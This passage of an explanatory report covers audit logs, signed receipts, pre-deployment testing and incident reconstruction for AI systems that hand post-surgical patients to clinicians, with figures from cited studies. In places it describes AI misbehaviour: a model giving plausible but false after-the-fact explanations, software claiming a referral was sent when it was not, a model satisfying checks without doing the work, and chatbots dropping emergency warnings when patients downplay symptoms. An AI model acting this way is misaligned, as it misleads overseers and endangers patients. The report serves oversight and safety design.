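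Clock errors are easier to handle. Every system should synchronise with a common time source and log how far its clock had drifted. Comparing entries from different organisations can also reveal errors. For example, if one log shows the AI system asking the switchboard for help at 19:07 and another shows the handoff being accepted through the switchboard at 19:06, at least one of the clocks must be wrong.

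Missing events are harder to detect. If every entry has a sequence number, a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry was lost. But if the software never wrote the entry, the next event takes number 42 and no gap appears. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the company's mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the account.

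A log can have gaps even if no one has tampered with it. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left some of the model's actions out of its log in 19 of 28 runs, though each log looked complete. When the model requested several actions at once, the software rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

The remedy is to keep a second record that the first system can't write to, and to check each record against the other. Dai and colleagues separately logged all traffic between the agent and the model, along with the programs the agent ran. Comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations in one set of runs, and the check for invented or changed text raised no alarm on 84 unaltered logs. In a related test, human readers who had only the agent's log noticed, by majority vote, only 37% of altered logs and wrongly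 suspected 10% of unaltered ones.

The detection rates come from short programming tasks, so they may not carry over to hospitals. Checking against a second record should still work there, and it is often easier because that record already exists. The phone company has a list of the calls the follow-up system made, and the text-messaging service has a list of the texts.

Someone can also delete the end of a log without breaking the chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' genetic engineering work, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If someone removes entries 2 and 3 from the knee patient's log, entry 1 still passes every check, but the record of Dr B's acceptance is gone. The witness therefore needs to hold the number of entries as well as the latest hash. Entries written since the last report to the witness are still unprotected,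 so reporting at every acceptance, halt and closure is better than reporting once a night.

All this limits what a hospital can claim from its logs. For example, a hospital might claim that a named surgeon accepted every urgent case in March within 15 minutes. By Zhao's reasoning, one authenticated failure would disprove the claim. To support it, the hospital must also show that its list of urgent cases is complete, which it can't do from the AI system's own log. If a necessary record is missing, the correct verdict is "undecidable", and the loss of the record is a separate finding. Zhao recommends fixing the policy, period, required records and decision rule before anyone looks at the data.

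### Records split among several organisations

A handoff usually involves more than one organisation. The vendor runs the AI system, a telecoms company carries the message, the hospital employs the surgeon, and prescriptions also involve a pharmacy. Even if each organisation keeps a sound log, the logs can miss what passes between them.

Suppose the vendor sends Dr A the full card, and a paging service cuts it off after 160 characters. Dr A's phone displays only the reason for the handoff and half of the next field. The vendor's log correctly shows eight fields sent, and the paging service's log correctly shows one message delivered, so an investigator could read both without suspecting that anything was missing.

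A signed receipt closes this gap. The phone app calculates a hash of what it received and sends the hash back to the vendor with the handoff number, the time and a signature. If the hash differs from the one the vendor calculated before sending, the package changed on the way, and the software can send it again or phone someone. Pharmacies should return the same kind of receipt for a cancelled prescription, showing the time as well as the date.

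*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) applies this to a referral that passes from a general practitioner to a consultant, a laboratory and an insurer. The software accepts only a statement signed by the receiver as proof of receipt, not a successful transmission or an entry in the sender's log. In tests on invented cases, it rejected all 17 sets of evidence that the researchers had made faulty or incomplete. A valid receipt from Dr A's phone would still prove only that the handoff was delivered, not that Dr A had accepted it.

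Signed receipts have no settled format yet. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes several competing schemes, and the receiving side signs in only some of them. A hospital may have to choose one scheme and write it into each contract.

Receipts are one of three ways to join up the records.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central log | One party, usually the hospital, collects everyone's entries. | The others have to trust whoever runs it. |
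| Exchanged receipts | Each party keeps its own log and signs for what it receives. | A missing receipt may mean a lost message or a receiver that didn't sign. |
| Shared ledger | The parties write hashes to a ledger that none of them can change alone. | It is complicated to run, and it doesn't preserve the entries themselves. |

A central log is the most convenient for investigators, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that making it tamper-evident doesn't by itself remove the need to trust the operator. If the hospital operates the log, it may well be a party to the dispute being investigated.

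Shared ledgers, including public blockchains, solve that problem but add complexity. Bindschaedler and colleagues built one into their own system, yet they consider a public blockchain justified only when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral witness in advance. Hospitals and vendors can avoid the added complexity by naming a timestamping service as the witness in their contracts.

The best arrangement for most hospitals is probably for each organisation to sign receipts, the hospital to collect copies, and a timestamping service to hold the latest hash. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats a shared log and records signed by each participant as foundations. It cautions that a signature shows that a participant stands by its record but doesn't prove that the action took place.

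### Why a model's explanation is weaker evidence

The exercise text had been in the queue since Tuesday, and no model made any decision at 19:05. If an investigator asked the AI system why it sent the text, it could generate a plausible but wrong explanation, such as that the patient's recovery seemed to be on track.

A model asked to explain an answer afterwards generates new text from the question and whatever records are available to it. The opinion article in Observer cites research showing that these explanations can misrepresent what produced the original answer, and recommends recording what the customer asked, what data the system retrieved and what it did.

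Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action the model proposed, what the software then ran, and what changed as a result. These can differ. On Friday evening, for example, a model might have proposed stopping all contact with the patient, while the software paused only the conversation. They leave the model's reasoning out of the log because its form varies between providers and versions, it can contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it.

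A fluent account can also mislead people and software reading the log. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to investigate agents' runs and label the evidence they cited. All three overestimated the share of that evidence that rested on anything besides the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Explanations that the system wrote before the decision belong in the log if a clinician saw them. They are part of the package, so they help to show what Dr B knew at 19:11, but they don't prove why the software acted as it did.

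### Retention, privacy and cost

Legal periods for keeping records vary enormously.

| Rule | Period |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, automatic logs | At least six months |
| US malpractice claims | Often two or three years from the injury or its discovery, and longer for children |
| Medical records in US hospitals that treat Medicare patients | At least five years |
| Security documentation under HIPAA | Six years |
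| EU product liability claims | Up to ten years after the product's sale, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear |

The EU's minimum logging duties do not yet apply to clinical AI. According to Zhao, the EU postponed them in July 2026, until December 2027 for emergency triage and August 2028 for medical devices.

US retention periods are longer, but it isn't always clear which one covers an AI system's log. Lawyers disagree about whether HIPAA's six-year requirement applies to raw audit logs, and a vendor may regard its log as technical data that it can delete after a few weeks. State law often adds its own retention period for medical records. The simplest solution is a contract that defines the handoff log as part of the medical record, requires it to be kept for about ten years (longer for children), and suspends all deletion as soon as anyone reports an incident.

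Limited storage is a weak reason to delete records earlier. Suppose a follow-up service makes 200 calls a day and each produces 40 log entries. At the 512 bytes per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, ten years of entries would fill about 15 gigabytes. Five minutes of ordinary telephone audio takes about 2.4 megabytes, so recordings of ten years of calls at that length would need roughly 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A second, independent record would need additional space. The one built by Dai and colleagues was 2.78 times the size of the logs it was used to check, mainly because two of the agents rewrote their whole log at every step.

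The cost of a witness varies widely. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, reporting this service's 2.9 million entries a year in groups of 100 would cost about $67 on a low-cost blockchain and about $200,000 on the main Ethereum network. For most hospitals, the larger expense will be staff time to look after the signing keys and investigate mismatches.

Privacy is a better reason to limit what is logged. A log this detailed contains patients' voices, diagnoses and worries, and ten years of it would be a valuable target for thieves. The usual approach is to encrypt the sensitive contents, store them separately and build the chain only from hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives each entry its own key, so a hospital can give an investigator the keys to three entries out of a thousand. This works only if the hospital controls the disclosure, because a court that obtained the key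 for a whole group of entries could open all of them.

Separate storage also makes deletion possible. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, erases the encrypted contents once the retention period ends but keeps each entry's hashes and the decision it recorded. The chain can still be verified, and the log records the erasure. It is uncertain whether this satisfies European data protection law, which gives people a right to have some data erased, because the remaining data may still be linked to a patient.

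Hashing alone does not make data anonymous. There are only about 40,000 possible birth dates for living people, so a computer can hash all of them in under a second and find the one that matches a stored hash. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing it prevents this.

### The Clinical Harness's audit layer

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* describes a design in which the log is part of the control system. The design, illustrated with osteoporosis care, has four layers. The first blocks unsafe inputs and actions, the second keeps a register of what each AI function may do, the third controls the order in which the functions run, and the fourth handles auditing and monitoring.

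The audit layer records users, versions, clinicians' actions, a hash of each input, every safety check that fired, and signals about the patient's outcome. For a function that estimates bone density from a routine CT scan, it would store a hash of the image, the scanner settings, the estimate and its uncertainty, and whether a later test confirmed the result. New entries can only be added at the end of the log. The harness can also use the log to restrict or suspend a function if clinicians keep overriding it or its results worsen for one group of patients.

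The idea is attractive because a log that somebody uses every week is more likely to be complete than one that is only opened for a lawsuit. But the design is a proposal without code or data, and a builder would have to extend it for handoffs because its list of contents doesn't include how the system chose a recipient or whether the message arrived. A hash of an input can confirm that a file is the one the system used, but can't recreate the file if the hospital has since changed it. A log that only allows additions still needs an outside witness if the organisation running it could replace the whole log.

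Automatic suspension also depends on a complete log. If surgeons correct the AI's advice by phoning patients, as Dr B had to, and nobody logs those corrections, the harness will count no overrides and keep the function running.

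## Testing the handoff chain before and during use

A hospital can look for such gaps before any patient depends on the system. For example, a staff member can play a patient on a follow-up call, a surgeon can phone back to correct the AI's advice, and a tester can check whether the correction appears in the log.

A full test plan covers the rest of the chain in five stages: silent running, planted faults, simulated patients, halt drills and live monitoring. They follow this order because the early stages can expose many mistakes while staff still do the work themselves.

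### The five stages

In silent running, the system processes real contacts and logs what it would have done, but sends nothing. For follow-up calls, a nurse talks to the patient while the software listens, with the patient's consent. The hospital then compares each handoff the software would have started with what the nurse did, and checks whether the surgeon it would have messaged was on duty. A clinician has to look at the software's alarms straight away, because one may signal an emergency that the nurse missed. This stage can take a while. If 5% of calls need a handoff, a service that makes 200 calls a day needs a month to collect 300 examples.

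To plant faults, testers break one link at a time in a copy of the system. They put an old phone number in the directory, swap two surgeons' shifts without updating the rota, cut the package off after 160 characters or delete a log entry. The trigger rules need tests too. *ClinGuard*, the control layer for clinical coordination software, requires every rule to be tested on cases where it must fire, cases where it must not, and cases with too little information to decide. For the knee patient's rule, these could be calf pain with breathlessness, a sore calf after a long walk, and a patient who says only that the leg "feels funny". After every change to a rule, the testers rerun all the stored cases, and a named person must approve any action that the old version blocked and the new one allows.

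Simulated patients, played by staff, actors or a language model, test the live system and the people around it. Most of the tests should fall at awkward times, such as ten minutes before a shift change or 3 a.m. on a Sunday, because randomly timed tests would rarely cover them. With two shift changes a day and a 15-minute deadline, only 30 of the day's 1,440 minutes carry the risk that made the message to Dr A fail, so only about six of 300 randomly timed tests would fall in those minutes.

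Some simulated patients should mention the breathlessness late or play it down. As *CARE-Bench* (2026) points out, a single snapshot can't show whether a system changes its advice when a patient discloses more. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play patients in conversations of up to ten turns with three health chatbots on WhatsApp. They first ran all the scenarios for a Kenyan chatbot from one WhatsApp contact, and the chatbot addressed a farmer as the new mother from the previous scenario. Each simulated patient therefore needs a separate phone number and record. A surgeon who accepts a simulated case should learn at once that it is a drill, so that real patients don't wait.

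In a halt drill, testers schedule harmless texts to test phones, order a halt at each of the four scopes, and see which texts still arrive. They record when the last text arrives and how long a named nurse takes to accept the affected patients. At least one drill should take place at night, with the person in charge not answering.

Live monitoring begins with a small group, perhaps one surgeon's patients. Every day, staff compare the handoffs sent with the handoffs accepted. Every month, they run a few unannounced simulated calls and review a random sample of the calls that the system did not hand over. If the model, rota program or phone supplier changes, the system goes back through the earlier stages that the change affects.

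### Pass criteria for the four claims

The hospital should write its pass criteria before the first test so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The following criteria would be reasonable for the follow-up service.

| Claim | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| The right clinician received the case. | In all 300 simulated handoffs, a named surgeon who was on duty accepted within 30 minutes, and in at least 255 of them within 15 minutes. |
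| The needed context came with the case. | At least 95% of packages have every critical item correct, and none presents a question that nobody asked as a normal finding. |
| The system could be stopped. | In every drill, no text reaches a test phone after the time limit for that scope of halt, and a named nurse accepts the affected patients within 15 minutes. |
| An outsider can check this from the records. | A reviewer with no stake in the result reconstructs 20 drills from the records alone, and finds every planted alteration and deletion. |

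The first criterion is strict. In the earlier hypothetical example, two independent routes together succeed 98.4% of the time, which gives them less than a 1% chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.984³⁰⁰). The service would be very unlikely to pass unless the third route, the call to a senior surgeon after 25 minutes, also worked.

A test can fail even if the patient is fine. For example, if Dr B happened to hear about the patient while walking past the switchboard and phoned, the test would fail because nobody accepted the handoff. Qi and colleagues similarly recommend judging AI agents on their process, including how complete their records are, as well as on their results. For the package, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) offers a scoring scheme for emergency triage tools that also grades the summary for clinicians. Summaries lose marks if they mislead or lack parts of SBAR.

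### What 300 tests without a failure can prove

If the follow-up system passes all 300 simulated handoffs, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A rate of 3% would almost certainly have produced at least one failure.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After *n* tests with no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

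For a service that hands over 500 patients a month, a 1% failure rate means five lost handoffs a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need roughly 475 tests in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. If engineers repair the fault, the count starts again because the repaired system is a different one.

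The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running ten scripts 30 times each gives much less information than running 300 different cases once each. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* that the chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%. If all 415 trials had been independent, the plausible range would have been about 3.5% to 8%. But the trials reused 28 emergency cases across 15 chatbots, so the researchers calculated a range of 1.8% to 15.9%.

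Small test samples can make a system look safer than it is. One of the chatbots that Mittal and colleagues tested screens people in India for a breathing-exercise programme. After the team revised it to address failures they had seen, unsafe enrolments fell from 4 of 18 to 0 of 14. That result is still consistent with a true rate of almost one in five. The revisions also made success in similar scenarios easier, so a hospital should keep back some test cases that the developers never see.

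### How ClinGuard checks each action

*ClinGuard*, a design published by a Duke University team in October 2026, builds many of these checks into the software so that they run on every action, not only during tests. Its main example is moving a hospital patient to a skilled nursing facility. Such a transfer is rarely an emergency, but it can stall in the same way as an urgent handoff if nobody confirms receipt.

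*ClinGuard* treats the work as a series of transactions instead of a chat. A chatbot can write "I have sent the referral" without having sent it. In ClinGuard, the referral moves between recorded states, such as from "packet drafted" to "packet sent", and must meet preconditions before each move. In the paper's example, the facility then has four hours to acknowledge the packet before the case goes to a case manager. The case stays open until the facility accepts or declines, or staff record another destination.

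A language model proposes each move but has no permission to carry it out. A separate component, the sentinel, compares the proposal with fixed rules and a frozen copy of the patient's data. The proposal has to pass five gates in order:

1. The action is within the software's permissions and respects privacy limits.
2. Every claim points to a source.
3. The action complies with hospital policy and the steps of the care pathway.
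4. The proposal is complete and consistent.
5. The action has a risk level, a named human owner and any sign-off it requires.

Checking stops at the first gate the proposal fails. The sentinel then gives one of four verdicts. "Approve" lets the action proceed, "revise" returns it to the model with a list of what is missing, "veto" blocks it, and "escalate" sends it to a person. Some rules depend on free text, such as whether a note describes a patient as unstable. If the software's confidence in its reading is below a starting threshold of 0.9, it treats the answer as unknown, and an unknown answer can never lead to approval.

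Every verdict goes into a signed, hash-chained ledger that the hospital runs, and the software periodically sends the latest hash to an outside witness. The ledger also records the exact version of the sentinel that produced each verdict.

The system has three levels of autonomy. At level 0 it runs silently, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 it can carry out defined, low-risk administrative tasks by itself. A circuit breaker lowers the level automatically after near misses, delays or signs that some groups of patients are getting worse service. A problem in a single case, such as a missing acknowledgement, can also stop an action in progress, but a trend across many cases can only lower the level. An alarm also goes off if the approval rate reaches 100% with no recent change in policy, because the model may be satisfying the checks without doing the work.

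If the software can't write to its ledger or confirm which policy version applies, it authorises nothing. That rule is sensible for a nursing-home referral, but it would be dangerous if a storage fault blocked the message to Dr A. Builders who copy the design should let urgent handoffs go out anyway and log the fault afterwards.

### ClinGuard's bench tests

The Duke team tested the design on 200 proposals based on synthetic patient records and 100 based on MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital records without names. They planted five faults in each proposal, one at a time, producing 1,000 faulty versions from the first set and 500 from the second. A fault counted as caught only if the right check fired on the faulty version and not on the original.

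| Planted fault | Caught, synthetic records | Caught, MIMIC-IV | What it might look like for the knee patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 56.5% | 37.0% | The package goes out without the date of the operation. |
| Invented policy | 99.0% | 100% | The AI cites a hospital protocol that doesn't exist. |
| Prohibited step | 100% | 100% | The software closes the case before anyone has examined the patient. |
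| Out-of-date information | 100% | 100% | The card omits that the patient has stopped taking apixaban. |
| Partial work reported as complete | 100% | 100% | The log says the reminders are cancelled, but one is still queued. |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% | |

The figures for missing prerequisites are low mainly because neither set of records contained a screening form that the rules require before a nursing-home placement, so the check already flagged the original proposals. Planting the fault still changed the check's result from a request for revision to a block in 95% of the synthetic cases and 91% of the MIMIC-IV cases.

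The checks added a median of about 0.1 seconds to transactions that took around 25 seconds, nearly all of which was spent waiting for the language model. The kill switch worked in 0.131 milliseconds. In one test, the team compressed a day's arrivals into 12 minutes, with peaks at the 07:00, 15:00 and 23:00 shift changes, and all 198 transactions finished. This suggests that the software can cope with the load at a shift change, but the test did not examine whether the software would contact the right person.

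The team derived the faults from the rules that the gates enforce, so the high catch rates confirm that the gates work as designed. They are little evidence of how the gates handle faults that break none of those rules, such as two surgeons swapping a shift by text message. The team plans to collect naturally occurring faults.

The tests involved no live patients, and no transaction reached approval. In the load tests, the sentinel sent back or escalated all 674 transactions it assessed, partly because forms and insurance records were missing. The tests therefore can't show whether its approvals would be safe. They do provide some evidence that the checks, apart from the one for missing forms, rarely raise needless alarms. Those other checks fired only twice on the 200 unaltered synthetic proposals, both times because the model had produced a malformed policy identifier.

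The kill-switch time covers only the software itself, so using even a switch this fast at 18:53 would not have stopped the 19:05 text. ClinGuard's connections for writing to a commercial EHR exist only as a specification. Three of the five authors have applied for a patent on the system, which gives them an interest in its success.

A proposed trial at Duke Health is meant to provide the missing clinical evidence. Groups of hospital units would switch from usual care to ClinGuard at random intervals, starting with silent running, then moving to level 1. The main measures would be the time to complete a placement and the amount of repeated work. A safety board would oversee preset triggers for lowering the system's autonomy or shutting it down. The trial was still a proposal in October, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had started. A good result would apply to nursing-home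 placements, which take hours or days, but not directly to a 15-minute surgical handoff.

### Handoffs that never happened

If the knee patient had said "a bit puffed" and the software had not recognised this as breathlessness, there would have been no handoff, and the handoff log would contain nothing about the patient.

Services can find missed handoffs by reviewing contacts that the system did not hand over. Suppose a system hands over 500 of 10,000 contacts, and clinicians judge that 400 of those needed it. Reviewers then listen to a random sample of 300 from the other 9,500 and find three that the system should have handed over.

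Three in 300 is 1%, which suggests about 95 missed cases among the 9,500. Because three is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 275 missed cases.

| Missed cases | Patients who needed a handoff | Share the system caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (low estimate) | 420 | 95% |
| 95 (best estimate) | 495 | 81% |
| 275 (high estimate) | 675 | 59% |

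The hospital can't tell from this sample whether the service catches as few as 59% or as many as 95% of the patients who need a clinician, which is a large difference. If the hospital reviewed 1,200 contacts and found 12 missed cases, the range would narrow to about 71–89%, but at ten minutes a contact the review would take 200 hours instead of 50.

Reviewers' mistakes matter a great deal when missed cases are rare. A reviewer who wrongly flags one contact in 100 would find about three "missed" cases in this sample even if there were none. A second clinician should check each flagged contact without knowing the first reviewer's opinion. The two will sometimes disagree. When 50 clinicians rated the cases in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, pairs of clinicians chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time.

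Hospitals can also look for harm directly, by matching contacts with emergency visits, readmissions and deaths over the following week. This finds more serious cases per hour of work than random sampling, but can't replace it, because it misses patients who went to another hospital and those who recovered despite the error.

### How often chatbots miss emergencies

Published tests of health chatbots give very different error rates. The most widely quoted figure comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, underestimated 52% of emergencies. In those cases, it advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

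That 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all from four case descriptions covering two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke, in a further 128 responses. So the tool has a serious weakness, but the study can't show that it misses half of all emergencies.

The format of the test also affects the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six other models. In the original study's format, a structured prompt answered with a letter, the models underestimated 17% of the emergencies. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's words, the models underestimated 21% with letter answers and 50% with free text. In every free-text error, the model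 advised getting help the same day, and the scorers placed that advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. Handoffs are easier to score because the log records whether the system started one.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Each model had only 50 such cases, so the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

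Chatbots can also fail as a conversation continues. Those that Mittal and colleagues tested usually recognised an emergency at first, then withdrew the warning when the simulated patient played it down. One simulated patient, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less, then added that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replied that a few small movements could be normal. The Kenyan chatbot initially maintained its warning in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after changes to its instructions and software. The South African chatbot improved less. It stopped agreeing that a child with possible meningitis could wait until morning, but never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

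Some of these failures came from the software around the model. In one conversation, the Kenyan chatbot raised a concern about a new mother's blood pressure, and the session closed when she sent a polite reply. In another, it referred a woman to a clinician, and the referral returned her to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu, so neither the chatbot nor a person received it. The team changed the software so that a session can't close while a serious concern is open, and a referral now puts the conversation in a queue for a human operator. Testers could not have found the cause from a transcript alone, so they also need the routing log.

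Patients are unlikely to report that a chatbot dropped a warning. Mittal and colleagues note that people tend to rate agreeable replies more highly, so a chatbot could score better on a satisfaction survey after leaving the warning out.

### The cost of a lower threshold

The simplest way to miss fewer emergencies is to hand over more cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overstate the urgency of other cases. Of the 786 errors across all the chatbots, 763 overstated urgency. The chatbots ranked cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between urgency levels. A hospital can adjust those thresholds, so it has to decide how many unnecessary handoffs it will accept to catch one more emergency.

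The model's stated confidence is a poor basis for setting that line. In the same study, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they underestimated, so a rule that handed over low-confidence cases would not have handed over any of them.

Suppose the service with 10,000 contacts lowers its threshold. It hands over 1,000 cases instead of 500 and catches 60 of the estimated 95 it was missing. The other 440 extra handoffs are unnecessary. At ten minutes each, the 500 extra handoffs take 83 hours of clinicians' time, or about 83 minutes for each additional patient caught. That is a good use of time if the patient has a clot in the lung, but probably not if the problem is a wound that could wait until Monday.

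The extra work can also cancel out the benefit. The change lowers the share of handoffs that are necessary from 80% to 46%. If clinicians respond properly to 98% of the necessary handoffs before the change, they help 392 of 400 patients. If the heavier load reduces this to 85%, they help 391 of 460. These percentages are invented, but they show why a hospital should measure clinicians' responses as well as the software's alarms whenever it changes a threshold.

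A single threshold for every problem is therefore a poor choice. Calf pain with breathlessness should go to a surgeon whatever score the model gives it. Less dangerous symptoms can have a higher threshold, and doubtful cases can go to a nurse who has protected time to sort them.

ClinGuard includes a procedure for setting each threshold. The software starts in silent running with a cautious value and collects a few hundred cases. Clinicians who did not write the rules then judge a sample that includes extra cases close to the cutoff. The person responsible for the pathway chooses the final value and records the reason, so an investigator can later see who set it and what risk they accepted. If staff later override too many alerts, the threshold goes back to silent running until clinicians have reviewed it again.

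## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Testing won't prevent every failed handoff. Suppose the knee patient survives but spends a week in intensive care, and the family asks why a surgeon took 22 minutes to phone. The hospital then has to reconstruct the evening from records that belong to several organisations.

### Eight steps after harm

1. **Care for the patient.** Clinicians treat the clot, stop all automated contact with the patient, and tell the patient and family what they know so far.
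2. **Preserve the records.** That night, the hospital tells every organisation involved to suspend deletion and to save its logs, software versions and settings.
3. **Correct the clocks.** Investigators work out how far each system's clock was from the true time.
4. **Build one timeline.** Every entry names its source.
5. **Mark the gaps.** A period with no record stays blank until somebody finds evidence for it.
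6. **Test explanations.** Investigators check each one against records that they did not use to think of it.
7. **Report the incident.** The hospital informs regulators and safety bodies, and gives the family the finished account.
8. **Change the system.** Engineers repair the fault, and the hospital repeats the tests that should have caught it.

Logs need to be preserved quickly because they can disappear. LawFuel's *Beyond the Hospital* warns that some systems purge access logs after 30 days, although OTLA Trial Lawyer (2023), a magazine for claimants' lawyers, claims that nobody can erase audit data. The records are also scattered. Hinshaw's *EMR and E-Discovery Part Two* points out that most healthcare institutions use software from several vendors and that medical devices may keep separate logs. For the knee patient, the sources of records include the AI vendor, the text-messaging service,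 the phone company, the switchboard, the rota software and Dr A's phone.

Staff memories also fade, and reading a timeline can change them, so an investigator would want Dr A's account before Dr A sees the logs. For legal statements, the law firm Hinshaw advises the opposite, that clinicians and their lawyers should look at the available data first so that the statement doesn't contradict it. A hospital can ask for a short unaided account that night and take formal statements later, but it should get legal advice before asking, because a court may be able to obtain the early account.

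### Correcting the switchboard's clock

Suppose the switchboard's log records Dr B's acceptance at 19:06:20, which would be before the deadline, but the vendor's log records the same acceptance arriving at 19:11:24. An investigator can use two messages between the systems to work out the difference between their clocks.

| Message | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system asks the switchboard for help | 19:07:10, vendor's clock | 19:02:12, switchboard's clock |
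| The switchboard reports Dr B's acceptance | 19:06:20, switchboard's clock | 19:11:24, vendor's clock |

Because a message can't arrive before it leaves, the request for help shows that the switchboard's clock was at least 4 minutes 58 seconds behind the vendor's, and the acceptance shows that it was at most 5 minutes 4 seconds behind. So Dr B accepted between 19:11:18 and 19:11:24 by the vendor's clock. The phone company's record of the patient's call can show whether the vendor's clock was right.

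### The timeline and its gaps

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 18:52 | The patient reports calf pain and breathlessness. The system looks up the on-call surgeon and messages Dr A. | Call recording, vendor's log, rota software's log |
| 18:52 | The message reaches Dr A's phone. | Signed receipt from the phone app |
| 18:52–19:00 | What Dr A was doing | **No record yet** |
| 18:53 | The system pauses the conversation but cancels no texts. | Vendor's log, messaging service's log |
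| 19:00 | Dr A's shift ends. The system does not check the rota again. | Rota, rota software's log |
| 19:05 | The exercise text goes out. | Messaging service's log, patient's phone |
| 19:05–19:14 | Whether the patient exercised | **No record yet** |
| 19:07 | The deadline passes, and the backup route starts. | Vendor's log, switchboard's log |
| 19:11 | Dr B accepts the case. | Switchboard's log (corrected), vendor's log |
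| 19:14 | Dr B calls the patient. | Phone company's record |

These records prove that the message reached Dr A's phone, and that acceptance came 19 minutes after the trigger, four minutes past the deadline.

The records can't prove whether Dr A heard the alert. A log might show that the phone played a sound, but the phone could have been in a locker. Dr A's account is the best evidence available, and investigators should label it as a recollection in the timeline. The patient can say whether they exercised.

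The records also can't show whether an earlier call would have changed the outcome. Moving the message to Dr B at 19:00 would probably have led to acceptance at 19:04, seven minutes earlier. How much those minutes mattered for the patient is a medical question that depends on the scans, the speed of treatment and how such clots usually progress. *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) notes that causation is already hard to show in medicine and that opaque AI models are likely to make it harder.

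### Testing explanations for the delay

A good explanation predicts other evidence that investigators can check. A lost message or a wrong number would have left no receipt from Dr A's phone, so the receipt rules out both. If Dr A was operating, the theatre's records should place Dr A there at 18:52. If the software kept waiting for a surgeon who had left, the rota software's log should show one lookup at 18:52 and none at 19:00, and it does.

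More than one explanation can be true. Dr A may have been operating, and the software still should not have waited after 19:00. Blaming the unopened message on Dr A alone would leave the software fault in place for the next patient.

The routing software follows fixed rules, so engineers can replay its decisions. They load the saved rota into a copy of the software, set its clock to 18:52 and check that it picks Dr A and then waits. They then add a second lookup at 19:00 and run the copy again. If the message now moves to Dr B, the repair would have worked in this case.

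The hospital should also search for other patients affected by the same fault. If a service makes 500 handoffs a month, spread evenly through the day, about ten of them will have a shift change between the handoff and its deadline.

### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Replaying a language model is harder. Suppose Dr B had received the poor package, which attributed the symptoms to muscle strain, and an investigator wants to know why the model wrote that.

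A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then usually picks among the likely ones at random. If it had a 30% chance of writing "muscle strain" and a 70% chance of writing "possible clot", a single rerun would probably name the clot. The vendor could then present a correct answer that is only weak evidence of what happened on Friday.

Engineers can make the software always choose the most probable word, but the output may still vary. Providers often process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which computers add numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the total. With rounding to three significant figures, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 from left to right, but to 1.01 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. When two words are almost equally likely, a difference that small can change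 which one the software chooses, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

By Monday the provider may also have updated the model, and the patient's record will contain the diagnosis of a clot. A model given that record would have information that nobody had on Friday.

For a fair replay, the hospital or vendor must have saved:

- the exact model version, with a way to run it again
- everything the model received, including hidden instructions, the transcript as it stood, and any records or results that other software supplied
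- the settings that control random choice, including the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of choices) if the provider offers one
- the original output and any changes that other software made to it

A hospital that rents access to a model usually can't save the model itself, so its contract should guarantee access to old versions. If the provider has withdrawn the version involved in the incident, investigators can test a newer one, but the result is weak evidence about the original.

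Investigators should then run the saved input many times. If 30 of 100 runs give muscle strain as the cause, the model was prone to this error. If none do, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, so the original summary may be genuine. Investigators can also change one input at a time. If removing the outdated apixaban entry cuts the errors from 30 to 5 in 100, that entry probably contributed. These tests show how often the model makes the error, but they can't establish exactly why it produced those words on Friday.

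### Decision2Care's saved decisions

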